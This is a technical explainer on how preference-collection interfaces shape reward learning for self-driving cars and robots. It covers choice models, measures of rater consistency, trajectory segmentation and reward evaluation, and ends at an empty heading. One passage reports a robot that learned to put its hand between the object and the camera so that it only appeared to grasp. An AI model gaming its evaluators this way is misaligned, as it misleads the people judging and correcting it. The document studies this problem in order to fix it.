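# How interface design affects the quality of human preference data for driving and robotics

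## How people's comparisons become a reward function

Preference-based learning trains robots and self-driving cars from people's judgments about recorded behaviour. A person watches two recordings and picks the better one, a program fits a scoring rule to many of these picks, and a learning algorithm then searches for behaviour that scores well. Many researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a broader term that also covers learning from ratings, corrections and other kinds of answer, and that most readers will know from chatbots. The people who answer, called raters, see the behaviour only through an interface with some video, a question and a few buttons. The interface's designers choose where the video starts, which camera it comes from and whether "about equal" counts as an answer, and those choices can affect how the car drives.

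Reinforcement learning uses trial and error to improve a policy, the rule by which a robot or vehicle chooses its actions. It needs a reward function, a formula that scores each moment of behaviour. A video game's score can serve this purpose, but nobody has such a formula for good driving. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) noted that the obvious substitutes are awkward too, because people struggle to demonstrate an aggressive driving manoeuvre or to say how much reward an action deserves. So they asked people to compare two driving trajectories, and their program constructed each new pair so that the answer would rule out as many candidate reward functions as possible.

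The same year, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used comparisons to train neural networks. Raters compared clips of one to two seconds and took three to five seconds per answer on average. With 700 answers per task, simulated robots nearly matched robots trained on the true reward. However, each run with human raters was done only once, and one of the researchers did the rating for two of the eight tasks. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea of learning from comparisons to two independent papers from 2011.

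### From a recording to a policy

A car that comes up behind a slow delivery van on a two-lane road can stay behind it or overtake. Training starts with the current policy driving many such encounters in simulation. Software stores each encounter as a trajectory, which is a sequence of states (positions, speeds, headings) and actions (steering, braking). A program then cuts the trajectories into segments, each short enough to watch as one clip, and pairs them up. Each pair, together with the question asked about it, is one query.

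The rater compares two clips: in clip A the car waits, and in clip B it overtakes. Christiano and colleagues let raters choose A, choose B, call the clips equally good, or say they couldn't compare them. Their software put all the weight on the preferred clip, split it evenly for a tie, and discarded the pairs that raters couldn't compare.

The program then fits a reward model, a function that scores behaviour, by adjusting its parameters to make the recorded answers as probable as possible. In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, Katz, Maleki and colleagues began with a weighted sum of four hand-written features: staying in lane, keeping speed, heading straight, and keeping clear of the other car. Suppose the overtaking clip scores two points higher than the waiting clip on speed and three points lower on keeping clear. If a rater picks waiting, her answer implies that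 three times her weight for clearance exceeds twice her weight for speed. Each further query adds another inequality, and together they narrow the range of possible weights. Fifteen licensed drivers answered 100 queries each. For fourteen of them, the model predicted new choices between 2% and 21% better after a neural network added a fifth feature fitted to that driver's own answers. Christiano and colleagues used no hand-written features and instead had a network score the raw observations and actions.

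The last step is ordinary reinforcement learning, with the reward model in place of a score. The cycle then repeats, because the new policy drives differently from the old one. A reward model fitted only to timid early driving will not have been trained on a car that cuts back in a metre ahead of the van. When Christiano and colleagues collected all comparisons at the start, their program for playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so the rallies went on indefinitely.

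### The choice model

Raters contradict each other and sometimes themselves, so the fitting needs a model of how a preference turns into a click. The usual one goes back to Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry in 1952:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R_A − R_B)))

R_A and R_B are the rewards of the two clips. Each is normally the sum of the rewards at every moment in the clip, though some later work replaces this assumption. The rationality coefficient, β, measures how strongly the rater's choices depend on the difference in reward. Suppose waiting is worth 1 more than overtaking. The rater then picks waiting 50% of the time at β = 0, 73% at β = 1 and 95% at β = 3. If the difference is only 0.2, she picks the better clip just 65% of the time, even at β = 3.

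One way to derive the formula is to assume that the rater perceives each clip's reward plus a random disturbance and picks the clip with the larger total. Kaufmann and colleagues explain in their survey that this yields exactly the same expression if the disturbances follow a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped. If β is 1 and one clip is better by 10, the formula predicts about one wrong answer in 22,000, but people hit the wrong button more often than that. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, which caps the probability of a correct answer at 95% however obvious the case.

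The formula contains β and the reward difference only as a product, so tripling β and dividing all rewards by three leaves every predicted choice the same. This makes it hard to compare interfaces. If raters who used to split 73 to 27 now split 95 to 5, the new display may have made them more careful or may have made the same difference look three times as large, and it is impossible to tell which from their answers alone. Kaufmann and colleagues state the general result that nobody can identify β without a calibration task whose reward is already known.

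Getting the overall scale of the learned rewards wrong often does little harm to the trained behaviour. In the simulations in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), setting the rationality level β to a default that was too low gave less accurate reward estimates than fitting β did, but the resulting behaviour was about as good.

### What an interface decides

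Whoever builds the interface decides what to show, how to arrange it, what to ask and how to record the answer.

Designers choose which behaviours to show, which stretch of each trajectory, from what viewpoint, and with what markings, such as speed or a planned path. A rater can't judge what the display leaves out. Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty for large torques (the turning forces at the joints) from the standard versions of their robot tasks because torque doesn't show on video. The choice of behaviours also matters. Katz and colleagues describe a pair of clips that a query-selection method picked for its information value. In one, the car repeatedly crashes into its neighbour, and in the other, it leaves the road and drives backwards. A rater's choice between them gives some information about collisions and lanes, but very little about how anyone wants to drive.

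Arrangement covers whether clips appear side by side or one after the other, which clip goes on the left, how many appear together, and the order of the queries. In *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues list habits known from survey research that arrangement can encourage: favouring the first or last item, or clicking the same option repeatedly to finish the task. They found no study that had measured these habits in reinforcement learning from human feedback, so the size of the effect there was unknown at the time.

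Raters comparing the same two driving clips may answer "Which clip is better?" and "Which car would you rather sit in?" differently. The instructions they receive are also part of the question. Christiano and colleagues told raters to prefer clips in which a simulated four-legged robot was standing upright, and the robot learned significantly better from the raters' answers than from answers computed from the task's own reward.

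Finally, the response format is the kind of answer the interface allows. If there is no button for a tie, a rater who thinks waiting and overtaking are equally good still has to pick one, and that choice is recorded as a preference.

### Noise, shift and information

An interface's design can change the random error in people's answers, which shows up in β, what people are judging, which shows up in R_A and R_B, and how much the program learns from a minute of the rater's time. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) divides the model's side of feedback quality in nearly the same way, into precision, unbiasedness and informativeness.

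If a small, blurry video of the van lowers β to 1, 73% of raters will pick waiting. With 100 answers, the observed share will typically be within about 4 percentage points of 73%. With 10,000, it will be within about 0.4 points, because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of answers. As answers accumulate, the reward difference calculated from the formula approaches its true value of 1. The blur therefore makes data collection more expensive, but enough additional answers can make up for it.

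Now suppose the video is crisp, but the camera sits low behind the car and the van hides the oncoming lane. Overtaking looks safe. Write s for what the display adds to the apparent difference between waiting and overtaking:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R_A − R_B + s)))

If s is −1.5, raters see a difference of −0.5, and at β = 1 only 38% pick waiting. As more answers come in, the share settles at 38% and the fitted difference converges on −0.5. The data can't be used to recover the true difference of 1. Raters with a higher β follow the difference they see more consistently, so they agree with one another more but are wrong more often. At β = 3, only 18% pick waiting.

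OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, a post about the same line of work, describes a similar case. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The developers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture as visual cues. Unlike in the van example, training actively searches for behaviour that scores well, so it finds the cases where the display makes behaviour look better than it is.

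Good interface design can correct some shifts. If raters favour whichever clip is on the left, a program can assign the sides at random. If waiting has a true advantage of 1 over overtaking, β = 1 and the left-hand clip gets a bonus of 1, raters pick waiting 88% of the time when it is on the left and 50% when it is on the right. The average is 69%, compared with 73% without the bonus. Across the randomised comparisons, the bonus favours neither behaviour and only adds a little noise. Randomising the sides can't correct the shift from the low camera, because that bonus goes to overtaking wherever the clip appears on the screen.

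A departure from a written reward is not always a fault. In the driving game Enduro, Christiano and colleagues' raters tended to reward any progress towards passing another car, and the program trained on their answers outperformed one that a standard algorithm trained on the game's own score. Saying that raters' judgments have shifted also assumes a reference judgment, and there may not be a natural one. Psychological research surveyed by Kaufmann and colleagues suggests that people often construct a preference while answering, so two displays can produce two different preferences, neither of which is the real one. A designer can still choose a reference, such as what raters say with the whole road in view, but needs to justify the choice. According to *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, systematic error is hard to measure without some reference.

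Averaging also requires that β not vary with the content of the clips. Suppose the reward for waiting is 1 higher than for overtaking both by day and by night, but night clips are harder to see, so β is 3 by day and 1 by night. Raters pick waiting 95% of the time by day and 73% by night. A program that assumes β = 1 throughout will infer a difference of 3 by day and only 1 by night, and the car it trains will be more likely to overtake in the dark. The extra noise at night has shifted the inferred reward. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes varying β from one query to the next according to how reliable the answer is likely to be. That would correct the error in the night clips if someone knows which answers are less reliable. *Human irrationality* (2021) suggests that such knowledge matters a great deal. In its tests with simulated people, in random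 decision problems and in a car environment, assuming the wrong kind of error damaged the inferred reward far more than the differences between kinds of error did.

People most often confuse low noise with information per minute. When β is known, a standard measure of how much one answer narrows the estimate of the reward difference is the Fisher information, β² × P × (1 − P). For a difference of 1, it is 0.20 at β = 1 and 0.41 at β = 3. A display that raises β from 1 to 3 therefore roughly doubles the information in each answer, but if raters also take three times as long, it yields less information per minute. For two clips of equal worth, the same improvement in β multiplies the information per answer by nine, so the slower display yields three times as much per minute. At β = 10 and a difference of 1, the Fisher information falls to 0.005 because practically everyone picks the better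 clip, and the answers no longer show how much better it is. Kaufmann and colleagues also point out in their survey that a noisy rater can reveal more than a perfectly reliable one, since how often she errs depends on the size of the difference.

*Asking Easy Questions* (2019) observes that a robot that chooses queries only to reduce its own uncertainty may choose ones that people find very hard to answer. Its method therefore weighs the information in a correct answer against the person's ability to give one. Other designs try to collect more answers in the same time. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues had people sort clips into groups and compare whole groups, and recorded 86.7% more preferences than with pairs. The gain in information depends on how independent those preferences are, because one mistake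 in a grouping can affect all the pairs derived from it.

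## How the quality of preference answers is measured

Noise, shift and information per minute are quantities in a model, so experimenters have to infer them from what they can observe: whether a rater gives the same answer when asked a question again, whether two raters agree, how long raters take, and how a robot trained on their answers behaves. Most of these observations depend on more than one of the three quantities, so a fair comparison of two interfaces needs several measures.

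### Asking the same question twice

Retest consistency is the share of repeated queries on which the same rater gives the same answer. It needs no true reward, only some extra queries. Suppose a rater comparing the waiting clip with the overtaking clip gives her usual answer with probability p. Two answers match if both are the usual one or if both are slips:

consistency = p² + (1 − p)²

If a rater answers each query correctly with probability p, independently of her earlier answers, she answers a repeated query the same way with probability p² + (1 − p)². At p = 0.9 this is 0.81 + 0.01, or 82%, so a rater who errs once in ten answers contradicts herself on nearly one repeated query in five. Random answers give 50%, the lowest value the formula allows. An observed consistency c gives the estimate p = (1 + √(2c − 1)) / 2, so a consistency of 68% implies p = 0.8.

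The formula assumes that there are two possible answers, that slips are independent, that the usual answer stays the same, and that every pair is equally hard. Psychologists make similar assumptions in true-and-error models. *Testing the Generalizability of the Priority Heuristic to Two-Stage Decision Making Tasks* explains that these models treat each choice as a mixture of a true preference and an error. Slips are not independent if a rater recognises the clips and repeats her old answer without judging again. A longer delay makes this less likely but gives her preference time to change. The score also depends on where the clips appear, since someone who always clicks the left-hand clip scores 100% if the repeat keeps the original arrangement and 0% if it swaps the sides.

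Differences in difficulty between pairs are harder to deal with. Suppose half the pairs are so clear that the rater never makes a mistake, and she answers the other half at random. Her consistency is 75%, the average of 100% and 50%. The formula converts this to p = 0.85, although her average p is 0.75. The formula always overestimates raters' reliability when difficulty varies in this way, because variation in p between pairs raises consistency by twice the variance of p.

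In practice, how often people repeat their answers depends heavily on how difficult the comparison is. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants compared the same pairs of chatbot answers again after three days. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 74% for pairs where they had first called one answer "much" better and 59% where they had said "slightly". A tie on the second occasion counted as a mismatch, so the two-answer formula fits only roughly. In *Experience and rationality under risk*, people repeated choices between options that the experimenters had deliberately made almost equally attractive to them, and 70.8% of their answers matched. A consistency of around 70% may therefore be good for near-ties but poor for obvious pairs.

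Evidence on recorded behaviour is less direct. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) searched the running feedback of 50 people on game-playing agents for nearly identical stretches of play at least 100 time steps apart. The same evaluator often gave these stretches very different values. They weren't true repeats, since the evaluators had seen more of the agent by the second stretch and may have changed their standards. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports a similar pattern in people's scores for similar chatbot prompts, and finds it in the typical annotator, not just in a careless few.

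### Agreement between raters

Inter-rater agreement is the share of queries on which different raters give the same answer. Some of that agreement is luck, and kappa statistics try to remove it:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

Cohen's kappa and Fleiss' kappa compare the observed agreement between raters, P_o, with the agreement expected by chance, P_e. Cohen's kappa covers two raters and calculates P_e from how often each rater uses each answer. Fleiss' kappa covers larger groups and calculates it from the pooled answers. Both equal 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the chance level.

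Kappa's correction for chance agreement depends on how the analyst labels the answers. Suppose two raters agree on 86% of van queries and each prefers waiting 90% of the time. If the labels are "wait" and "overtake", chance agreement is 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%, and κ is 0.22. If the analyst instead labels the same answers "left" and "right", and the program has randomised the sides, chance agreement is 50%, and κ is 0.72. Kappa values from two studies are comparable only if both studies code the answers in the same way and use similar material.

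The treatment of ties also affects agreement figures. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), two groups of annotators compared pairs of chatbot answers and marked the first as better, the same or worse. The groups agreed on 70% of 209 items and gave opposite verdicts on only 4.5%. On the remaining quarter, one group chose a winner and the other marked a tie. Agreement rose to 77% when the researchers considered only the items with a winner.

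Careful raters can still disagree. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated the similarity of two texts on a five-point scale. When they repeated a rating after a long delay, with the order reversed, the new rating was always within one point of the original. Between raters, Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that handles ordered scales and missing answers, was 0.61 for similarity of form but only 0.33 for similarity of meaning. "Within one point" is a lenient standard, but these results suggest that people held fairly stable views that differed from one another. Experts can disagree too. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues describe a language project in which the researchers agreed with each other on only 60% of a small subset of the judgments. A program that pools everyone's answers treats stable disagreement as noise and fits a lower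 β, even though sharper video would not reduce the disagreement.

### Contradictions among three clips

Preferences are transitive if someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The three comparisons have eight possible sets of answers. *Measurements of Rationality* lists the six that fit a ranking, and the other two are cycles. Random clicking produces a cycle 25% of the time. A rater who has a firm ranking but slips on each pair with probability e produces a cycle with probability e(1 − e), or 9% at e = 0.1. This is half the rate at which she would contradict herself on a repeated query. If cycles occur at much more than half that rate, the cause is probably something other than equal, independent slips.

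An interface can cause cycles even when the rater makes no random errors. In a third clip, the car tailgates the van. Comparing waiting with overtaking, the rater notices the oncoming lane and picks waiting. Comparing overtaking with tailgating, she notices the tiny gap and picks overtaking. Comparing tailgating with waiting, she picks tailgating because the closer car seems to be making more progress. She judged each pair by its most visible difference, and no single reward function fits all three answers. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* also names mixed motivations as a source of cycles. It proposes reporting the share of intransitive triplets alongside any ranking, but notes that violations are relatively scarce.

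Counting cycles in a rater's choices can mislead, because random errors can also produce them. In a 2015 commentary, Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter criticised the index of intransitivity in another team's paper, *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, because it was not based on a model of choice. One alternative they used is weak stochastic transitivity, which requires that someone who picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, also picks A over C at least half the time. Testing this requires repeating each choice many times. In *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, participants made each of ten choices 15 times. Those with brain damage varied from one repeat to the next, but their choices still fitted a probabilistic ranking. In *Dominance and transitivity*, Birnbaum had 220 people judge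 every problem four times and estimated about 3% violations, using a model that separates violations from random errors. The absence of cycles is weak evidence of quality, because a rater can rank clips consistently by the wrong criterion.

### Checking answers against a known reward

None of the measures so far can detect a shift that affects every rater in the same way. A known-reward study can, because researchers teach raters a reward function, such as a payment per metre and a fine per collision, and count how often they pick the clip that scores higher. However, this tests whether people can apply a taught rule through the display, not whether the display brings out their own preferences about driving. Raters may also answer wrongly because they misunderstood the rule. Researchers have to decide, too, how to score a clip that ends before the consequences of the car's decisions are visible.

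Under the choice model, accuracy also depends on how much the two clips differ in reward. Fitting β removes this effect by using the known reward differences to find the β that makes the recorded answers most probable. The β values for different displays are comparable only if the reward scale is the same.

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* used a short calibration with four known reward functions and five queries for each. The researchers found that overestimating β does more damage than underestimating it. Suppose a rater mistakenly picks the worse of two clips whose rewards differ by 1. Under the true reward function, that answer has a probability of 27% if the program assumes β = 1, but only 0.7% if it assumes β = 5, so at the higher value one mistake nearly rules out the true function. The researchers also found that a fitted β improved learning even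 when simulated people made systematic errors. This helps with training but makes diagnosis harder, since a low β may reflect systematic errors as well as noise.

### Ties, speed and effort

The tie rate is the share of queries on which the rater answers "about equal". It can be measured only if the interface allows ties. After a redesign, more ties could mean that raters can no longer see a difference, that they have stopped reporting differences they don't see, or that they are choosing the quickest answer. The tie rate also depends on the material being compared. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, it ranged from 9.8% to 21.1% under one standard prompt, depending on which chatbot had written the answers, although the response scale was the same. Pairs of identical clips help with interpretation, because a tie is the right answer for them. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional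 Lens* included identical pairs to catch inattentive raters.

Answers per minute should include viewing time, and it means little without an error rate. If the two clips are equally likely beforehand to be the preferred one, an answer that is right with probability p supplies 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits of information, which is 0.53 bits at p = 0.9 and 0.28 at p = 0.8. A redesign that lowers p from 0.9 to 0.8 therefore has to nearly double the answers per minute to collect the same amount of information in the same time. This calculation covers only random error, so it doesn't justify collecting answers faster with a misleading display.

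Researchers often measure effort with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that covers mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, perceived performance, effort and frustration. A lower score may mean people can keep answering for longer. In *CRED* (2026), participants answered six queries for each of two robot tasks and found the new method's queries less mentally demanding and easier to evaluate. The researchers also compared the learned reward functions with a known one, which matters because easy queries don't necessarily produce accurate answers.

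Raters' confidence gives some indication of how reliable their answers are. In the chatbot retest, "much better" answers were more repeatable than "slightly better" ones. But confidence can rise along with error. Researchers can check for this by grouping answers by stated confidence and counting how many in each group are correct, which again requires a known reward or a reference judgment.

### High scores without better answers

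Suppose a designer prints a comfort score, calculated from braking and steering, beside each driving clip, and every rater picks the clip with the higher score. Retest consistency and agreement are both 100%, and κ is 1. The preferences contain no cycles, and raters answer quickly and report high confidence and little effort. But if the same raters saw the whole road and no score, they would prefer the other clip in 40% of pairs, mostly because the smoother car passes too close to something. If those preferences are the reference, only 60% of the original answers are valid.

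A plain video might produce the reference answer 85% of the time, with independent errors. Two answers to the same question would then agree only about 75% of the time, so the plain video would look worse than the display with the comfort score on every measure based on the answers alone. Collecting more answers would average out the plain video's random errors but not the other display's systematic error. Testing the reward model on held-out answers from that same display wouldn't reveal the problem either, because a model that scores comfort would predict them perfectly.

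The choice of pairs can inflate the measures even when the display is the same. The table applies the choice model to raters who share one reward function and have β = 1. The program randomises which side each option appears on, and all pairs in a set have the same reward difference.

| Measure | Hard pairs (difference 0.5) | Easy pairs (difference 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the true reward | 62% | 95% |
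| Retest consistency | 53% | 91% |
| Agreement between two raters | 53% | 91% |
| Kappa, with answers coded left or right | 0.06 | 0.82 |
| Cycles among three clips spaced by that difference | 21% | 0.4% |
| β fitted to the known reward | 1 | 1 |

A team that discards close calls will therefore report better numbers even if its raters haven't changed. There can be good reasons to discard them. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested its models only on the clearer preferences because the weaker ones had proved so unstable. Its 72.8% prediction accuracy applies only to those clearer cases.

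### From answers to a reward function and a policy

Researchers use the answers to learn a reward function, so they also measure the quality of that function. When it is a weighted sum of features, a common measure is alignment, the cosine of the angle between the learned weights and the true ones. It equals 1 when the two sets of weights are proportional. Relative reward measures behaviour instead. The robot plans with the learned weights, and researchers divide the true reward it collects by the most it could have collected. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) notes that both measures require the true weights. Log-likelihood, which measures how probable a person's answers are under the learned model, doesn't require them, but it doesn't directly show how the robot would behave.

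The need for a true reward is a serious restriction because, as *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) points out, people use reward learning when nobody can write the reward down. For self-driving cars, *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) finds no apparent way to evaluate a learned reward without the true measure of good driving.

Even where the true reward is known, the usual measures predict behaviour poorly. *Do we use the Right Measure?* (Wilde and Alonso-Mora, 2023) gives a small example in which a robot trades path length against jerkiness, and the user weights both at 0.5. One estimate puts 0.4 on length and 0.6 on jerkiness, and another reverses these weights. Both have an alignment of 0.98. On one route, the first estimate reduces the user's reward by 0.08 and the second by 0.52. On another route, the first reduces it by 0.17, while the second produces the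 ideal path. This happens because changing the weights can leave the planner's path unchanged over some range, until a small further change sends the robot around the other side of an obstacle.

Wilde and Alonso-Mora prove that, in the worst case, the lost reward can be arbitrarily large even when alignment is just below 1, and that a high reward in a training scene guarantees nothing about the reward in a new one. They also simulate three tasks: steering a mobile robot, driving a car, and serving drinks with a robot arm. The average correlation between alignment and relative reward was 0.41, 0.45 and 0.45, respectively. In the driving task, it ranged from −0.39 to 0.96, depending on the user and the scene. The correlation between relative reward in a training scene and relative reward in a test scene was 0.44, 0.48 and 0.80 for the three tasks.

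These experiments used simulated users and involved no learning. They treated every randomly drawn set of weights as a possible estimate, including many that a competent algorithm would never return, so the correlations may differ among estimates of realistic quality. The results still give reason to doubt an interface study that reports only a gain in alignment.

Neural reward models have a similar problem. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a sufficiently low test error guarantees good behaviour. But for any fixed level of error, there are realistic data distributions under which the trained policy still does badly, mainly because training leads it into situations rare in the data. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* partly addresses this with a measure that uses a model of how the environment changes and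 compares rewards only on transitions close to the training data. In simulated physical tasks, this measure predicted policy performance significantly better than earlier ones.

Researchers can also train a policy with the learned reward and watch how it behaves. This comes closest to what a buyer of the robot cares about, but the result depends on the learning algorithm, the random seed and the test scenes as well as on the raters. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) found that a learned reward can fail when used to train a new policy from scratch. One well-behaved policy is therefore weak evidence about the quality of the reward, and even weaker evidence about the interface used to collect the answers.

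### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proposed a measure that replaces the true reward with a person's ordering of trajectories. For each pair the person has judged, a program checks which trajectory the reward function scores higher. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC) is then

TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

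P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward function put in the same order, and Q is the number that they put in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs that only the reward function ties, and Y₀ is the number that only the person ties. The result ranges from −1, for a complete reversal, to 1, for full agreement. Without ties, it is twice the share of matching pairs, minus one.

Their driving example gives a successful trip 10 points, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. The fourth option has a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash. Its expected score is 9 − 5 = 4, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked. Most people would prefer to stay parked. The reward function agrees with people on the other five pairs, so TAC is (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67. A crash penalty of more than 90 would correct the order and raise the coefficient to 1. TAC weights all six pairs equally,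 although the reversed pair determines whether the car accepts a 10% chance of crashing.

TAC stays the same when rewards change but the ordering of trajectories doesn't, such as when every reward is doubled. It depends on which trajectories the person judges, so Muslimani and colleagues recommend using trajectories that show varied behaviour. In their small grid-world task, scores based on 12 trajectories correlated highly with scores based on 1,200. They also warn that TAC can mislead if the stated preferences don't reflect what the person believes. In the comfort-score example, TAC would be 1 if the analyst took the ordering from the raters who had followed the score.

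Some evidence suggests that pursuing a high TAC leads to better policies. In the same work, eleven practitioners chose between pairs of reward functions. They picked the one that trained better policies 65% of the time without TAC and 93% of the time with it, and their average workload on a seven-point scale fell from 3.19 to 1.96. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), practitioners tuned eight reward weights for a simulated moon lander. The six who saw TAC produced rewards whose policies landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the five who didn't (p = 0.042). The groups were tiny, and because the participants were engineers working with reward functions, neither study tested whether a display improves raters' judgments.

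### What a clean interface test needs

Showing people the same pairs in every display prevents differences in difficulty between pairs from being mistaken for effects of the design. In *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback* (2025), each participant judged the same 25 pairs of robot trajectories in three displays, so the researchers could count how often a person's preference changed with the display.

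Raters sometimes contradict themselves even when the display stays the same. Researchers therefore need to repeat pairs within each display to separate this inconsistency from reversals between displays. Suppose raters give their usual answer with probability 0.9 in one display and 0.8 in another, on equally hard pairs. They would repeat their own answers 82% of the time within the first display and 68% within the second. If their usual answers are the same in both, agreement between the displays should be 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%. If the observed agreement were 60%, the usual answer would have reversed on about 29% of pairs.

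The sample also has to be large enough to detect a difference between displays. If each display gets 100 repeated queries and raters are consistent on about 75% of them, the standard error of the difference between two displays is about 6 percentage points, so a gap of 10 points could easily be due to chance. Answers from the same rater tend to be similar, which increases the uncertainty. Adding raters therefore usually helps more than giving the same few people more queries.

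Half the raters should start with one display and half with the other, so that practice and fatigue don't affect one display more than the other. Within each display, the program should randomise the order of queries and swap the left and right clips in half of the repeated queries. Repeats should be far enough apart that raters are unlikely to remember their earlier answers.

Finally, the test needs an outcome that neither display can influence. A taught reward function is one option, and driving performance in new scenes is another, if the performance measure captures what people want. In *Improving user specifications for robot behavior through active preference learning* (Wilde, Blidaru et al., 2020), users set traffic rules for a factory robot and then chose between alternative routes. Within 20 choices, the robot's performance improved by 14% on average, and different users' rules became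 more alike. Task time is measured separately from the answers, but a display that exaggerated the time saved by breaking a rule could produce the same improvement. For the delivery van, researchers could have a separate group ride through the same encounters in a full driving simulator, with the oncoming lane in view, and compare the answers from each display with that group's answers.

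## Where a trajectory is cut: what theory predicts and what has been tested

Before a rater compares two clips, a program sets where each one starts and stops. It often takes a fixed number of steps from somewhere in the recording, so a clip may end when a car is only halfway past a van. The rater then has to say which clip is better without knowing how either one turns out. "Better" can mean at least three things here, and the rater's choice between the same two clips can depend on which one is meant.

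### Three readings of "the better segment"

The standard reading is partial return, the sum of the rewards inside the segment:

partial return = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ

Nothing after the cut counts. To take the future into account, one needs two more quantities. V(s), the value of a state, is the total reward the car can expect from state s onwards if it acts as well as possible. Q(s, a) is the total it can expect if it first takes action a and acts as well as possible after that. If a is the best action, Q equals V. Otherwise it is lower. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people judge a segment by its regret, which adds up these shortfalls:

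regret = [V(s₁) − Q(s₁, a₁)] + … + [V(sₙ) − Q(sₙ, aₙ)]

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, distinguish regret from the change in expected return:

change in expected return = partial return + V(end) − V(start)

To predict choices, a program substitutes one of these quantities for R_A and R_B in the Bradley-Terry formula, reversing the sign of regret because less regret is better.

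In a deterministic setting, where every action has only one possible result, the change in expected return is the negative of the regret. Each shortfall is then the value of the current state minus the sum of the reward received and the value of the next state. When the shortfalls are added up, the values of all the states between the first and the last cancel.

Regret and change in expected return can rank clips differently when outcomes depend on chance, because regret reflects only the decision, while change in expected return also includes luck. Suppose waiting behind a van is worth 5. Overtaking before a bend is worth 8 if the road is clear and −92 if something is coming, which happens one time in twenty. On average, overtaking is worth 0.95 × 8 − 0.05 × 92 = 3, so its regret is 2. Suppose a rater sees a clip in which the road happened to be clear. The car has ended up with 8 where it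 could have expected 5, so its expected return has risen by 3. The waiting clip scores zero on both measures, so it is better than the overtaking clip by 2 on regret but worse by 3 on change in expected return.

### The coin and the goal

Partial return and regret can rank segments differently even when nothing is random. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues illustrate this with a delivery vehicle on a grid. Each move gives a reward of −1, a coin gives +1, and reaching the goal gives +50 and ends the task. Suppose the vehicle starts 10 moves from the goal, so the starting state is worth 50 − 10 = 40. In segment A, it makes three moves away from the goal and picks up a coin. In segment B, it makes three moves towards the goal.

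A's partial return is −3 + 1 = −2 and B's is −3, so A is better by 1 on that measure. But A ends 13 moves from the goal, where the value is 37, and B ends 7 moves away, where the value is 43. Adding the end value and subtracting the starting value of 40 gives a change in expected return of −2 + 37 − 40 = −5 for A and −3 + 43 − 40 = 0 for B. A's regret is therefore 5 and B's is 0, so B is better by 5 when measured by regret.

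The result on partial return depends on where the program ends the clips. Suppose the vehicle in A turns around after taking the coin and drives straight to the goal, and that a vehicle can stand still at the goal without penalty.

| Cut after | Partial return of A | Partial return of B | Regret of A | Regret of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 moves | −2 | −3 | 5 | 0 |
| 9 moves | −8 | −9 | 5 | 0 |
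| 10 moves | −9 | 40 | 5 | 0 |
| 16 moves | 35 | 40 | 5 | 0 |

A is ahead by 1 until the ninth move. One move later, B reaches the goal and A is behind by 49. When both trips are complete, A is behind by 5, which equals its regret. Knox and colleagues note that the two readings always agree when both segments start in the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no chance. With shorter clips, the two readings can disagree.

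It matters because the program has to assume one of them when it fits the reward model. Suppose a rater sees the three-move clips and picks B because the vehicle is getting closer to the goal. A program that assumes partial return compares three moves and a coin in A with three moves in B. The moves cancel out, so the program can fit her answer only by giving coins a negative reward, even though she doesn't dislike them.

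If the program gives every move on the map its own score, it makes a different mistake. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) considers what happens when people answer by regret and the program treats their answers as partial return. The best-fitting scores are then the negative shortfalls: −2 for each move away from the goal, 0 for each move towards it, and −1 for the move that picks up the coin. A vehicle that follows these scores drives straight to the goal on this map, which hides the mistake. The scores depend on where the goal was, so if the next delivery is to another address, they still lead to the old one.

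### How raters fill the gap

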